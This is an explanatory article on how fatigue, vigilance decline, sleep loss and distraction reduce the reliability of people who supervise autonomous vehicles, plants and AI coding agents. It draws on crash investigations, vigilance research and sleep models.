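# How fatigue, distraction, noise, temperature and illness reduce the reliability of people who supervise AI and autonomous systems

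## The human operator as a safety component

In safety engineering, a human operator is a person who supervises an automated system, on site or remotely, and whose job includes noticing or correcting its failures. Examples include test drivers in self-driving cars, control-room staff in chemical plants, remote agents who advise robotaxis, and programmers who approve an AI coding agent's commands. Designers often rely on the operator much as they rely on a brake or an alarm. The machine makes mistakes, and the system stays acceptably safe because the operator catches most of them. But operators sometimes fail too, and how often depends on how well they slept, what distracts them, how hot or loud the room is, and whether they are coming down with an infection.

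The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Some laws now require this kind of oversight, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a process does not in itself improve outcomes. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the operator needs a means to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role. An operator can meet all four conditions at the start of a shift and still fail to oversee the system after dozing off.

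### Three supervisory jobs

An operator may watch a system continuously for failures, answer questions from the system, or decide whether to approve each of its actions. These tasks are quite different, although people often call all of them "keeping a human in the loop".

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 45 mph struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman in the driver's seat was there to watch continuously. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had to monitor both the road and the automation, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. The software detected the pedestrian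 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay hard braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

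Nothing in this job prompts a person to stay alert. Uber's test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times herself with the automation driving. She had to keep watching the road throughout every trip in case she was needed for a few seconds.

In remote assistance, a person at a distance answers requests for advice from a vehicle that continues to drive itself. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. No crash followed. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*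 (2026), does not explain the wrong answer, so the incident is not evidence of fatigue or distraction.

The agent in Novi did not have to keep watch for hours, because the car's software determined when to request help and what question to send. But the agent had to understand a scene already under way in another state. The car in Austin had stopped correctly before it requested help, and the agent's answer turned a safe state into an unsafe one. In Tempe, by contrast, the operator failed to correct an error that the automation had made.

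Programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, have supervised it by approving individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which the agent asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. After approving many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which the company calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. This is the company's own figure, published in support of dropping manual approval as the default on most plans, and the company acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

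Each approval is a small decision with the evidence on the screen. There are no sudden emergencies or long idle waits, so the strain comes from repetition. The operator should read the four-hundredth prompt as carefully as the fourth, even after 399 harmless ones.

### Human error probability

Engineers include people in risk calculations by using the *human error probability*, the chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. If operators overlook 5 out of 100 comparable hazards, the estimate is 0.05. The estimate applies to a task under stated conditions rather than to a person's general ability, and the same operator will have a different probability for reading a dial than for diagnosing a fault.

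A *performance shaping factor* is any condition of the person, the task or the surroundings that raises or lowers the human error probability. Boring (2010) notes in *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* that analysts used to think mainly of harmful factors but have begun to catalogue helpful ones too, since good training or a clear display can lower the probability. Many methods multiply a nominal error probability by a number for each factor, above one for harmful factors and below one for helpful ones.

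The human error probability enters the safety of the whole system through a simple product:

*uncaught hazardous errors = hazardous errors by the automation × probability that the operator misses one*

The numbers in the table are illustrative and come from no study.

| Illustrative case | Hazardous automation errors per 1,000 hours | Chance that the operator misses one | Uncaught errors per 1,000 hours |
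|---|---|---|---|
| Rested operator | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Degraded operator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Better automation, operator who seldom checks | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With the same software, one hazardous error goes uncaught every 10,000 hours under a rested operator and every 2,000 hours under a degraded one. For a fleet of 100 cars that each run ten hours a day, the interval between uncaught errors shrinks from ten days to two. Not every uncaught error ends in a crash, but whether it does depends on luck or some other safeguard.

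In the last row of the table, the improved automation makes a tenth as many hazardous errors, but the system as a whole is no safer than it was with the rested operator, because the person has stopped looking. Whether real operators relax that much would have to be measured, but there is support for the direction of the effect. The NTSB, citing earlier research, states that people are worse at detecting automation failures when the failures are rare.

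The product is a simplification in two ways. First, it treats the operator's misses as independent of the automation's errors, but heavy rain, for example, might make it hard for both a camera and the person behind the windscreen to see. If so, the operator is more likely to miss an error when the automation is more likely to make one, and using an average miss rate overstates the system's safety. Second, the product leaves out errors that the operator adds, such as the wrong answer in Austin, which need a separate term.

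### Hits, misses and false alarms

Experimenters cannot tell from a miss rate alone why somebody missed, so they usually borrow terms from signal detection theory, which treats every judgement as a choice between "something is wrong" and "all is well". Stopping a dangerous action is a *hit*, and letting it through is a *miss*. Stopping a harmless action is a *false alarm*, and letting it through is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that the operator stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions stopped. For a pure detection task, the human error probability is one minus the hit rate.

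From these two rates the theory derives two separate properties of the observer. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. The *response threshold* is the amount of evidence that the person wants before acting. The usual formulas are

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A larger *d′* means better discrimination, and a larger *c* means more reluctance to raise the alarm.

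Suppose an operator starts the day with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, which gives a *d′* of about 2.6 and a *c* of zero. Some hours later the hit rate has fallen to 70%. If false alarms have fallen to 2%, *d′* is still about 2.6, so the operator can tell the cases apart as well as before but has become reluctant to act. If false alarms have risen to 30%, *c* is still zero but *d′* has dropped to about 1.0, so the operator has become worse at telling the cases apart. The operator misses 30% of cases either way, but reluctance may be reduced by instructions or an easier way to raise a doubt, while poorer discrimination calls for rest, a better display or a different person.

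Anthropic's 97% approval rate does not by itself show how well users catch dangerous commands. If 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who rejects 30 at random has the same rate but stops, on average, only about one dangerous command. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

### Conditions of the person, the task and the surroundings

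Sleepiness and illness are conditions of the operator, monotony and interruptions are part of the task, and noise and temperature are part of the surroundings. This grouping is rough, but it helps identify which problems a change of operator can solve. If a rested operator takes over from a sleepy one at midnight, the new operator is alert but still faces the same monotony and heat.

Boring discusses a proposal by Galyean to use only three factors: the individual, the organisation and the environment. Some methods list more than 50. Including the organisation makes sense because employers set many of the other conditions. About five months before the Tempe crash, Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two operators to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed the colleague who might have noticed them using a phone.

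Conditions also overlap. An analysis reported by Boring covered 82 incident reports from US nuclear plants, divided into 651 subtasks. The ratings for available time and stress tended to move together, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis subtasks. He cautions that the plants reported the incidents themselves and that the data are only an example. Still, an analyst who multiplies an error probability by separate numbers for time and stress may be counting the same effect twice. Heat and fatigue could be double-counted in the same way when heat ruins a night-shift worker's daytime sleep.

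People use "fatigue" for several states that need different remedies. *Sleepiness* is the drive to sleep, which depends on time awake, past sleep and the time of day. *Fatigue* in the narrower sense is tiredness caused by the task itself. Researchers call it *passive fatigue* when it comes from long, monotonous monitoring with little to do, and it can develop even after a good night's sleep. *Automation complacency* is checking a system less because it has usually been right, and it can occur without any tiredness.

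The investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe separates fatigue from distraction unusually well. The operator had an opportunity for more than 12 hours' sleep before her shift on 17 March and for 7 hours before the day of the crash, and she had been driving on duty for about 45 minutes. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, so more sleep would have changed little. But she had spent 34% of the time in motion looking down, including one unbroken gaze of 26.5 seconds about 15 minutes into the trip. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a television show on duty can also be seen as plain misconduct, and the NTSB's finding allows for both explanations. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cameras pointing at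 the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to produce jobs of this sort, using process plants such as chemical works and some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support. Broadly, the operator must monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

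People monitor automated systems poorly. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more variables, the person cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" to have the operator verify the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better.

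Taking over manual control also goes badly for other reasons. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information. Because something has already gone wrong by then, the operator needs more skill than usual, despite having lost some through lack of practice.

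Her paper is a brief argument built on other people's studies, and not all of it applies equally to every supervisory job. The half-hour limit concerns watching for rare visual events, so it applies far more to the Tempe operator than to a programmer who regularly has to answer on-screen questions, although the Tempe operator's long gazes away from the road began well within the first half hour. The loss of manual skill matters wherever a person may have to take over, so it hardly affects a remote agent who never steers. That agent is still fully affected by lacking a picture of the current state. The EDPS extends the point that operators cannot check the automation from plants to automated decisions on matters such as welfare and credit, where the operator often has neither the time nor the expertise to redo the analysis.

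Bainbridge recommended different safeguards for fast and slow failures, rather than less automation. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, she recommended that operators spend a short period of each shift in hands-on control, or practise on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

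## Loss of vigilance while monitoring automation

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare but important events and notice them. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge quoted comes from research that began in the Second World War. British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips, and the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, notes that these operators were well trained and obviously motivated. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to discover why they missed the blips.

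### Mackworth's clock

In 1948, Mackworth published a laboratory study that simulated the essentials of the radar operators' job. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the task. For two hours, observers watched a thin hand move in regular steps around a plain white background, like the second hand of a clock, and reported the double jumps it made at rare and irregular moments. Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and they also use the term when reactions slow down over a watch.

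*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research from Dalhousie University, reproduces three early curves of detection rate, each from a different laboratory and all with about 30 signals an hour. One falls from roughly 85% to 75%. The other two start around 70% and end slightly above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours. For those two groups, the human error probability rose from about 0.3 to nearly 0.5 while the task stayed the same.

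Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so safety rules that only tell operators to stay alert may not work either.

Later experiments measured how quickly vigilance declines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can appear within the first few minutes. The operator in Tempe had been on duty long enough for the full decline to occur, although distraction by her phone explains the outcome more directly.

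### Competing explanations

According to the *depletion* account, watching for rare events is hard work that draws on a limited supply of attention, which cannot recover while the watch continues. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes this as the predominant explanation for the loss of vigilance.

*Underload* theories assume the opposite, that the task demands too little. They propose that arousal drops for lack of stimulation, or that the person starts responding automatically. In the mind-wandering version, attention stays active but turns to the person's own thoughts, which is how *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* distinguishes mind-wandering from mindlessness.

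A third possibility is that sensitivity holds steady while the response threshold rises. *The vigilance decrement* describes Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, which suggests a reason. People begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, so they report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. If this is right, an operator who misses more signals late in an uneventful shift may be adjusting fairly sensibly to how rare signals are.

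| Account | Predicted effect of adding a small extra task | Predicted change in responses |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | No benefit, or a steeper decline | Lower sensitivity (*d′*) |
| Underload or mind-wandering | A gentler decline | Periods with few responses of any kind |
| Shift in response threshold | Little effect, unless it changes how often people expect a signal | Fewer hits and fewer false alarms, with the same *d′* |

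The accounts can all be partly true, and the threshold account mostly describes what changes, not why. Still, experiments can partly separate them. In 1979 Parasuraman had people listen to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, so they had to compare each tone with their memory of earlier ones. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of speed and task, which suggests that listeners grew more reluctant to report a signal in every condition. Sensitivity fell only in the memory task at 30 sounds a minute.

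That result suggested that real loss of sensitivity occurred only in demanding tasks. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies, found the loss across a much wider range of tasks. The average standardised drop was 0.73, which is fairly large for this kind of research.

In 2016, Thomson and colleagues challenged the whole body of evidence that sensitivity falls during vigilance tasks. Most people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. If they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall, but their false alarms cannot fall much further. The formulas then show a loss of sensitivity even though only the threshold for responding has changed. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and gave one group occasional lures, the names of other creatures, which produced enough false alarms to measure.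 Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers pooled all the responses, but only the threshold changed when they compared the targets with the lures alone.

*The vigilance decrement* accepts that this artefact is real but rejects the conclusion that sensitivity never declines, partly because Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older literature. The artefact also shows up in a large 2021 study by Luna and colleagues, where sensitivity appeared to decline only among participants who had few false alarms to begin with.

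McCarley and Yamani tried to avoid the problem in 2021 by varying the strength of the signals. A person who has stopped attending will miss even strong signals, so this method can identify lapses. Their study found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the same approach confirmed only the threshold shift and the lapses. Those two are now the best-supported parts of the decrement, while the loss of sensitivity is still disputed.

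The effect of extra tasks is more directly useful to designers, and some good evidence on it supports the depletion account. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, a 2026 paper, cites experiments in which performance declined more when the job placed a heavier load on working memory. But Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, found that a little extra work can help. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video from a simulated self-driving car. A vehicle passed in the opposite lane about every two seconds, 1,350 in all, and participants had to press a key when one crossed the centre line, which happened 68 times. One group had no other task. Another also answered eight yes-or-no general knowledge questions spread over the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The last group answered eight questions about the road scene,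 such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

Across all groups, hazard detection fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8% in the last. The general knowledge group missed about 2% of hazards over the whole drive, while the other two groups each missed about 5.5%. Average reaction time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds, and the questions did not significantly change that rise. The missed hazards matter much more than the slower reactions, which add less than two metres of travel at 45 mph.

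If depletion alone caused the loss of vigilance, both sets of questions should have done harm or at least no good, whereas if underload alone caused it, both should have helped, especially the more engaging road questions. Mishler and Chen conclude that both processes operate. They suggest that the road questions made people more alert but also competed for the visual attention that the hazards required. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

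They also treat a fall in measured sensitivity as evidence of depletion. Their measure, *A′*, can fall when only the response threshold moves, as *The vigilance decrement* explains. Applying the formula for *d′* to their average hit and false alarm rates gives about 4.2 in the first quarter and 3.6 in the last, so some of the loss in sensitivity may be real. These figures are only a rough guide, because averages hide the people who raised no false alarms.

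### Supervised driving in simulators

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At level 3, the driver may do other things while the car drives itself, but must take over when the car signals. At levels 4 and 5, the car does not need a person to take over within the conditions it was designed for. The Tempe operator's job was closest to level 2 supervision.

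In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues tested for a vigilance decrement by having participants watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. Participants also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, which counts against the idea that the job is merely too easy. In a follow-up described by Mishler and Chen, detection got worse when Greenlee and colleagues made hazard locations less predictable and events more frequent, which favours the explanation that monitoring depletes attention.

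The 2018 study shows a decline over time under automation, but not whether manual drivers would have declined less. NASA's Fatigue Countermeasures Lab compared manual driving with supervising automation directly. Across three experiments, participants completed two 48-minute simulator drives on a flat, monotonous country road with little traffic. They controlled the car themselves in one drive and kept their hands on the wheel while the car drove in the other. Electrodes recorded brain activity and the eye movements typical of falling asleep. Participants felt sleepier, showed more signs of nodding off and reacted more slowly when supervising than when driving. The effects were stronger in people who were short of sleep.

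Passive fatigue, which differs from the active fatigue that follows prolonged hard driving, is one explanation for a result like this. NASA's results probably reflect both passive fatigue and sleepiness that the dull drive exposed, and more sleep would relieve only the sleepiness. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, drivers with passive fatigue are likely to disengage from monitoring and find something else to do. Some of the distraction that investigators record may therefore begin as boredom.

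### How far laboratory tasks resemble the job

Mackworth's observers sat alone and watched one hand on one dial, which is not much like driving a car or running a power station. In *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) of Delft University of Technology tried to measure the difference for driving. They compiled 18 features of the classic situation from the most cited vigilance paper of each decade. These include an isolated observer, rare and brief signals, frequent harmless events that look similar to the signals, a long monotonous watch and no feedback. They then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against the list.

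In 39 of the tasks, both the signal and the response were part of normal driving, such as steering back after drifting out of lane. These tasks had on average 36% of the classic features. The other 30 tasks, which involved something foreign to driving, such as pressing a button when a tone sounded, averaged 64%. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the well-known decrement overlaps little with what researchers study as driver vigilance.

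The 36% figure is easy to overinterpret because the driving tasks contradicted only 18% of the features on average, and the publications gave too little detail to judge the remaining 46%. They stated a signal rate for only 8 of the 39 driving tasks, although the rate is central to any vigilance experiment. The comparison also weights every feature equally, though some surely matter more than others.

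Only 1 of the 39 driving tasks clearly presented signals and harmless events one after another, so that the driver had to compare them from memory, whereas 15 of the 30 other tasks did. A pedestrian stepping off a kerb, for example, stands out from a scene the driver can already see. Parasuraman found loss of sensitivity only in fast tasks that relied on memory, so his result may not apply to driving. Growing reluctance and lapses are not limited to such tasks.

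Laboratory experiments may exaggerate or understate the problem. Real hazards are often larger and last longer than a double jump of a clock hand, and people detect longer-lasting signals better. But laboratory signals are far more frequent than real failures. Mishler and Chen's participants saw 68 hazards in 45 minutes, while the supervisor of a mature system might go weeks without one. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, which should make real supervision less reliable.

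Researchers cannot easily remove the mismatch, because they need a reasonable number of false alarms to estimate sensitivity using signal detection theory. They can produce more false alarms by weakening the signals or adding lures, but the psychologist Harry Jerison warned in 1977 that this might remove the features that make vigilance tasks worth studying.

Control room operators watch many sources at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues with 6 to 36 sources, in which performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though observers missed signals throughout. An earlier study by Jerison with three displays found a decline that began with the first signal, and the chapter does not reconcile the two results. For a control room, the overall miss rate may be a better guide than the decline over time, since an operator who misses many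 signals at a steady rate all day shows no decline.

### Results from real cars

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had participants drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on the road, both manually and with the level 2 system switched on. The drivers also performed a separate detection task, and the researchers tracked their response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance on this task declined more over time with the automation on than in manual driving. Responses were slowest in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to their interfaces, but the cars differ in many other ways.

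The results of a test-track study were less alarming for level 2. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) had 23 people with no experience of automated cars ride in a prototype around a two-kilometre loop near Stuttgart. Each person spent 17 minutes on each of three tasks, in varying order: driving manually, supervising at level 2 and riding at level 3. The researchers recorded brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) and asked participants about workload and sleepiness.

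With level 3 automation, people rated their workload 11 points lower than at level 2 and 14 points lower than in manual driving. They also felt sleepier than when driving manually, by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. Their EEGs showed less theta activity, which tends to rise with workload, than in manual driving. They also showed more alpha activity, which tends to rise with drowsiness. Both EEG differences were small to moderate. Level 2 did not differ significantly from manual driving on workload, sleepiness or either EEG measure.

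This appears to conflict with the results from NASA and from Biondi and colleagues, but it does not refute them. Fifteen minutes may be too short for passive fatigue to build up, and with 23 people a modest difference could easily go undetected. Figalová and colleagues also measured how people felt and their brain activity, rather than whether they noticed hazards. The level 3 result concerns a slightly different danger, because those drivers did not have to watch the road. Their safety depends on how quickly they can resume driving well when the car prompts them to take over.

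The on-road evidence supports the claim that supervising a level 2 car slows responses over time more than driving it does. It does not yet confirm the steep fall in hazard detection seen in the simulator, because neither study counted the real hazards drivers missed. Counting them would be difficult, since real hazards are rare and researchers cannot ethically create dangerous ones in traffic.

### Predicting and countering the decline

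*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, tries to predict when vigilance will fail, early enough to intervene, using studies in healthcare and a driving simulator experiment. Prediction worked best when it combined the person's circumstances with physiological measurements, but the useful predictors differed between the two fields. In healthcare they included sleep, the surroundings and heart rate. In driving, the important circumstances were experience, workload and susceptibility to distraction, and the best physiological predictor was how drivers' eyes fixed on a virtual meeting they were attending while driving. This measure may capture distraction more than declining vigilance. A model built for nurses would need to be tested again before anyone used it on drivers.

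The dissertation also reviews 52 studies of ways to maintain vigilance and sorts them into 18 strategies. It describes four groups as the most sustainable in real work: sleep and breaks, things people consume, meditation or mindfulness, and changes to the task or its context. Breaks have been a known strategy since Mackworth's first experiments.

Adding a second task can either help or harm vigilance. Mishler and Chen cite a 1985 truck simulator study in which a brief voice task every 15 minutes improved driving, and an air traffic control experiment in which clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace prevented the decline in vigilance. They also cite a meta-analysis in which phone use while driving made hazard detection worse. The helpful tasks were short and did not coincide with the events people were watching for, while the harmful ones tended to be continuous and to load working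 memory. Answering an occasional spoken question is therefore less likely to impair a supervisor's monitoring than holding a long phone conversation. Planted test events might also help, by raising the number of signals the operator expects.

Training may help where signals take a consistent form. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until they could do it almost automatically, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. Performance on tasks that still required deliberate effort declined as usual. However, the failures that supervisors of automation most need to catch are often ones that nobody has seen before.

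Warnings are the other main option. In the dissertation's driving experiment, drivers responded significantly faster at a takeover after an emergency-style warning than after a calmer, planned-style one. But an urgent warning can help only when the automation detects that the driver needs to take over.

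## Sleep loss, time of day and long shifts

NASA's simulator experiments showed that a dull supervisory job can reveal sleepiness, but no task makes up for sleep the operator has already lost. Sleepiness depends on time awake, past sleep and the time of day, so researchers can estimate when in a shift it will be worst.

### The two-process model

Most such estimates start from the two-process model of sleep. *Process S* is sleep pressure, which rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. *Process C* is the daily rhythm of the body clock, which continues whether or not the person has slept. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, recounts developing the model in Zurich around 1980. His group kept people awake for 40.5 hours and then recorded the slow brain waves typical of deep sleep. The waves were stronger the longer a person had been awake, but faded at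 the same exponential rate after sleep deprivation as on a normal night.

Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, set out the equations. On a scale where 0 means no sleep pressure and 1 is the ceiling, they are

*awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) · e^(−t/18.2)*

*asleep: S(t) = S₀ · e^(−t/4.2)*

where *t* is the number of hours since waking or falling asleep, and *S₀* is the pressure at that moment. While a person is awake, the distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion every hour, so pressure climbs quickly in the morning and more slowly at night. During sleep it falls much faster than it rose. According to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*, the constants 18.2 and 4.2 come from an experiment with eight healthy people.

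The simplest version of the daily rhythm is a cosine wave, *C(t)*. For young adults, Skeldon and Dijk place its low point at about 06:00, so it peaks at 18:00. Subtracting it from sleep pressure gives overall sleepiness:

*B = S − 0.12 · C*

With their constants, a person who is free to sleep dozes off when *B* reaches 0.67.

For an operator who normally sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00, repeating the equations until the daily cycle stops changing gives a sleep pressure of 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. Suppose this operator works a first night shift from 18:00 to 06:00 without a nap beforehand. At the start, after 11 hours awake, sleep pressure is 1 − 0.907 × e^(−11/18.2), or 0.50. At the end, after 23 hours awake, it is 1 − 0.907 × e^(−23/18.2), or 0.74.

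| Clock time | Hours awake | Sleep pressure *S* | Effect of daily rhythm | Sleepiness *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 (waking) | 0 | 0.09 | +0.12 | 0.21 |
| 18:00 (shift starts) | 11 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| 00:00 | 17 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 03:00 | 20 | 0.70 | +0.08 | 0.78 |
| 06:00 (shift ends) | 23 | 0.74 | +0.12 | 0.86 |

Sleepiness more than doubles over the shift, and time awake and time of day each account for about half of the increase. It passes 0.67 shortly after 00:30, so the operator has to resist sleep for the rest of the shift, more than five hours. Sleeping from 15:00 to 17:00 would lower the final sleep pressure from 0.74 to 0.64, close to its level at a normal bedtime. These numbers measure the tendency to fall asleep, not the probability of human error, so a doubling of *B* does not mean twice as many mistakes.

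People can stay awake past the threshold through what Skeldon and Dijk call "wake effort", extra stimulation that raises the threshold. Light, coffee and motivation can all provide it. Borbély lists bed rest, warmth, darkness and a lack of social contact as conditions that lower the threshold. Many night monitoring jobs involve all of these except bed rest.

The two processes don't account for *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and slow thinking just after waking. It is worst in the first minutes and usually fades within about half an hour, though it can last longer after sleep loss or when someone wakes from deep sleep. Models that include it add a third term that is large on waking and then decays. Sleep inertia matters most for operators who are on call or nap during a shift. An engineer who wakes to an alarm at 03:00 has less sleep pressure than a colleague who stayed up, but may be less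 able to make a good decision in the next five minutes.

### Several short nights in a row

Laboratories have mostly studied total sleep deprivation because it often produces large deficits in less time, as the review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* explains. Operators are more likely to lose an hour or two a night for weeks. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) tested the effects of this kind of loss by randomly assigning healthy adults aged 21 to 38 to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for 14 nights. In a separate experiment, other volunteers went three nights without sleep. The experiments had 48 participants in total.

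The main measure was the number of lapses, meaning responses slower than half a second, in a reaction-time test that participants took every two hours through the day. Over the two weeks, lapses increased steadily in the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, and faster in the 4-hour group. The 8-hour group showed no reliable decline in performance. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a scheduling-software company, the 6-hour group ended about as impaired as people who had missed one night's sleep, and only the 4-hour group reached the two-night level. The paper's abstract combines these two groups, stating that six hours or less a night caused deficits equal to as many as two nights without sleep, and readers often take this as the result for six hours.

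Participants felt sleepier after the first short nights, but their sleepiness ratings then rose only a little while their performance kept getting worse. The 4-hour group felt no sleepier than the 6-hour group despite performing worse. Van Dongen and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of their growing impairment. An employer who relies on operators to report when they are too tired to work will therefore miss some operators who are too tired.

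Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time participants had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, which is about 2.2 hours over this limit, or 30 hours over two weeks. For someone who sleeps four hours a night, the two-week total is 58 hours. The true totals are slightly higher, because people are awake for some of their time in bed.

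The two-process model with the constants given above does not reproduce a steady rise over two weeks. If a person cuts their sleep from eight hours to six, sleep pressure on waking closes 91% of the gap to its new steady level each day, and settles at about 0.17 after two days. Recordings of slow brain waves agree with the model that sleep pressure levels off quickly. In the 2003 experiment, these waves responded to the first short nights and then hardly changed, and *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* also reports little evidence that the drive to sleep accumulates from night to night. The model may therefore describe sleep pressure correctly but miss a slower process that affects attention. Skeldon and Dijk suggest that longer time constants, of around 45 hours, may suit simulations of performance, but these simulations would still level off after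 about a week.

Not every experiment has found a steady decline. Soon's summary also covers a study by Belenky and colleagues from the same year, in which 66 volunteers spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed each night for a week. Reaction speed in the 5-hour and 7-hour groups fell and then seemed to stabilise, but it had not returned to normal after three nights of eight hours. One week may have been too short to see a later decline. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people limited to 5 or 6.5 hours deteriorated at about the same rate in the first week. In the second week, the rate of increase in lapses rose from 1.8 to 4.8 in the 5-hour group and stayed close to 1.9 in the 6.5-hour group.

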